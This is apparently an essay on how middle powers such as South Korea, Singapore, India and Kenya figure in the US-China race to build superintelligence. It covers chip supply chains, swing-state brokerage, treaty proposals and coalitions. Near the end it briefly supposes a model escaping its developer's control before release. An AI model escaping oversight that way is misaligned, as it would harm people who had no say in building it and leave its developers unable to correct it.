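Forethought, a research group in Oxford, expects American companies to build superintelligence and suggests that the United States might then produce 99 per cent of the world's output. It advises middle powers (influential countries other than the two superpowers) to help the United States and to bargain with it while it still needs their help to beat China. The advice is for liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Kenya and Brazil have much less to bargain with.

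These writers do consider other countries, but they leave the main decisions to Washington, or to Washington and Beijing. That is reasonable as a forecast of who will build the most powerful AI. The AI Futures Project estimated that everyone else had about 10 per cent of the world's advanced chips in 2024. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that both use too little computing power to count as frontier developers. oiip argues that no other state could secure every part of the AI supply chain, however much it spent.

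The two-country simplification holds only for a short time. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The simplification also covers only who can build superintelligence, not who could help prevent it or whose interests should count. A writer can use two countries for a forecast without bias, but judging the outcome only by what it does for those two is biased.

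### Countries that make the chips

America's lead in chips depends heavily on foreign companies. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make most of the world's memory chips. Americans who argue that racing makes an American win more likely are therefore assuming that the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments will keep cooperating. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) overlooks this dependence when it claims that middle powers control none of the compute, model weights or advanced systems they need.

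However, they would struggle to use this power against Washington. American rules can cover goods made anywhere with American technology, and Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons. Taiwan's factories also make the island worth seizing, which is one reason Rendall and colleagues worry that a race could lead to war there.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies what countries in this position can do. Tran calls them "technological swing states", meaning that they have enough technical ability to matter and enough freedom to avoid committing fully to either side. The paper compares three of them through case studies. It uses ideas from network theory about how a position between two powers can give a country influence, but it doesn't build a formal model or measure that influence.

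| Country | Where its influence comes from | What Tran thinks it does |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Memory chips, and close ties to both powers | Delays commitments and keeps its options open |
| Singapore | Undersea cables, data centres and trusted rules | Works with each side on particular subjects |
| India | Standing in the Global South and in American-led groups | Changes how governments describe the problem |

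South Korea sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024, but it is an American ally. When Washington restricted chip-making equipment, Seoul won exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Tran considers this a successful use of delay but warns that it depended on American goodwill. That warning proved right in August 2025, when Washington issued a new licensing rule. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of Biden's diffusion rule as partial protection, although Trump's administration soon scrapped that rule. Delay gave the companies time to adjust without giving Seoul a say in the policy.

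### Countries that won't choose a side

Tran's more original claim is that secrecy about AI gives these states an opportunity. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, and the two powers can't credibly verify each other's capabilities or promises. A third country that both trust could test systems, certify them and translate between different sets of rules. Singapore published a framework for governing AI in 2019, and industry groups have used it as a template. India used its presidency of the G20 in 2023 to move the discussion from security towards development and inclusion.

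India also hosted the February 2026 summit in the series that began at Bletchley. Tran, writing beforehand, expected the summit to strengthen India's role as a broker. Hosting is useful because the host can choose the agenda. But the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration and went on building more powerful models, so a summit's declaration is poor evidence that the host has changed what either country does.

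Tran chose three countries that all have some influence, so the comparison can't show how often this approach fails. The paper gives no example of Washington or Beijing accepting a Singaporean certificate in place of its own checks. The United Arab Emirates, which Tran leaves out, is less encouraging. It has money and energy for data centres and had good relations with both the United States and China, yet its leading AI company, G42, agreed to phase out Chinese equipment as it sought American chips and a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft.

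How much it matters that some countries refuse to choose between the United States and China depends on what winning the race means. David Sacks proposed that America wins if the world runs on its technology. By that definition, India and Brazil can deny it part of the victory by building their own systems, as they have already done for digital payments. Their refusal may matter less if winning means gaining a decisive strategic advantage, because the winner may not need them as customers.

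*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), the Cambridge anthology whose contributors warned that race talk could be self-fulfilling, includes two essays that bear on other countries. In the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle calls the arms-race metaphor "actively harmful" to middle powers because it makes their national interest look like a matter of picking a side. She thinks American and Chinese companies are competing for market share, and that people have mistaken this for a contest between nations. About two thirds of trade in manufactured goods is in components, so she wants each government to find the weak points in its own supply chains, support open models and use public purchasing to build up domestic companies. This is sensible advice if AI is like electricity. But Coyle dismisses the idea of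 superintelligence next year as "fanciful" and doesn't say what a middle power should do if it arrives in five years.

Verity Harding, formerly DeepMind's head of policy, argues in her essay that AI has no finish line. She says a race leaves countries with only one rule, "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up", in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly. She prefers to compare AI to the Space Race, in which rivals agreed on rules. The Space Race shows that rivals can cooperate, but it was also mainly between two countries, so it is a strange model for giving others a larger part. The anthology has a similar gap. Its twelve contributors include a former Japanese foreign minister and two envoys for the Paris AI summit, but nearly all the others work in Britain or the United States.

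In a separate essay, *Beyond the AI arms race*, Aleksei Turobov (2026), one of the contributors, reports that his team analysed 1,041 policy documents from bodies including ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. The team had expected the documents to divide along geopolitical lines but found similar priorities, such as accountability, data protection and help for workers. On transparency, ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense locally. The agreement is real but requires little of governments, because they can endorse accountability without limiting which AI systems anyone trains.

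### Risks they didn't choose

Schwab and colleagues write that middle powers have to govern models made by companies they "cannot license or tax". For example, a developer's choices about training data and safeguards largely determine whether its model will produce sexual images of children, but people in any country may use the model to make them. An accident with a far more powerful model could do worse harm to people who had no part in deciding to build it.

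The earlier worked example shows why people outside the race might judge it differently. Suppose an American puts v, the value of a Chinese win, at 0.3, while someone in Nairobi who expects to have little influence under either power puts it at 0.9. If China will race regardless, both should prefer that the US race too, provided this adds nothing to the existing 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If racing raises that chance, the American should still prefer it up to about 46 per cent, but the person in Nairobi only up to about 23. These numbers are invented, and many outsiders would value a Chinese win differently. Someone in Taipei may well think worse of it than any American does.

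Dangers from AI could also originate in the Global South. Abungu and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers might train powerful models in those countries' data centres or on their supercomputers, or hire workers there to rate a model's answers, and that someone there might modify an open model dangerously. The point about data centres now has the most support, since Chinese companies have since trained models in South-East Asia. The point about supercomputers looks weaker. India had built 18 under its national programme, but leading AI companies now use clusters of 100,000 chips.

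Other critics think even the choice of risks to discuss favours the powerful. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist who works in Dublin, saw progress in the varied attendance at the 2025 Paris summit, but wrote in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* that the summit overlooked AI's links to "global market concentration, corporate power consolidation and state-backed surveillance", and to a military arms race. People who fear a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence have reason to agree with much of this, since they also worry about concentrated power.

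### Who decides for everyone else

AI-safety advocates have a good reply to anyone who calls extinction a Western concern. They can say that extinction would kill people in Nairobi as surely as people in New York, and that a permanent world tyranny could rule both. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

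A shared wish to avoid disaster doesn't answer the complaint about who decides, because people who have that wish can still disagree about how much to give up and who should give it up. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. It would also ban keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The United States and India would both keep today's AI, but the United States would give up its lead and India would give up the chance to catch up. India might think that fair in exchange for survival, but the draft doesn't guarantee it a seat on the council that could change the limits.

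If anything, a shared danger strengthens the complaint, because the more a decision could harm Kenyans, the better their claim to a say in it. That applies to an American decision to race as much as to a joint decision to stop. The best defence of a small council is that nearly two hundred governments couldn't agree in time, and that many of them don't represent their own people. That may justify letting a few states act in an emergency, but it is a poor reason to exclude the others from setting the rules beforehand.

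Excluding other countries also creates practical problems. India considered the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, so India refused to sign and later built its own. Abungu and colleagues give examples from climate policy and drug patents, where poorer countries changed international rules by insisting on their need for growth or public health. They worry about what would happen if those countries decided that highly capable AI was essential to their development. A treaty that looked like two rich powers protecting their position would encourage that view.

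Schwab and colleagues report that eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 AI convention, none of them in Africa or South Asia. That same year, according to Turobov, the African Union asked for global rules that would "reflect the perspectives of the Global South".

### Coalitions of middle powers

Some AI-safety researchers now give other countries a larger role. In a later post, MIRI's treaty team argues that a halt could work without every country's agreement if a coalition controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have more bargaining power under this approach than under the original draft, because a coalition without them wouldn't control the supply. They could ask for seats on the council in return for joining.

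Others want middle powers to work together whether or not the superpowers agree. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) proposes small partnerships between countries with complementary strengths. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* suggests a shared institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, to pool money and oversee risky work. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) more modestly recommends that countries build enough capacity to keep a choice between American and Chinese systems, without trying to make everything themselves.

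These plans conflict. Forethought's advice works best while America fears losing to China, so it gives middle powers a reason to want the race to continue, but a coalition for restraint needs them to want it to end. Washington could also offer each member chips or protection in exchange for leaving the coalition.

Middle powers' laws suggest that most aren't yet ready to restrain anyone. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one, and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none legally required the developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Almost all the bodies set up to evaluate AI could test a model but had no power to act on the results. Schwab and colleagues also discuss criticism from Anton Leicht, who thinks middle powers should stop trying to control frontier development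 and concentrate on how people use AI at home. He may be right about what Canada or Brazil can achieve alone, but rules on use would come too late if a model escaped its developer's control before release.
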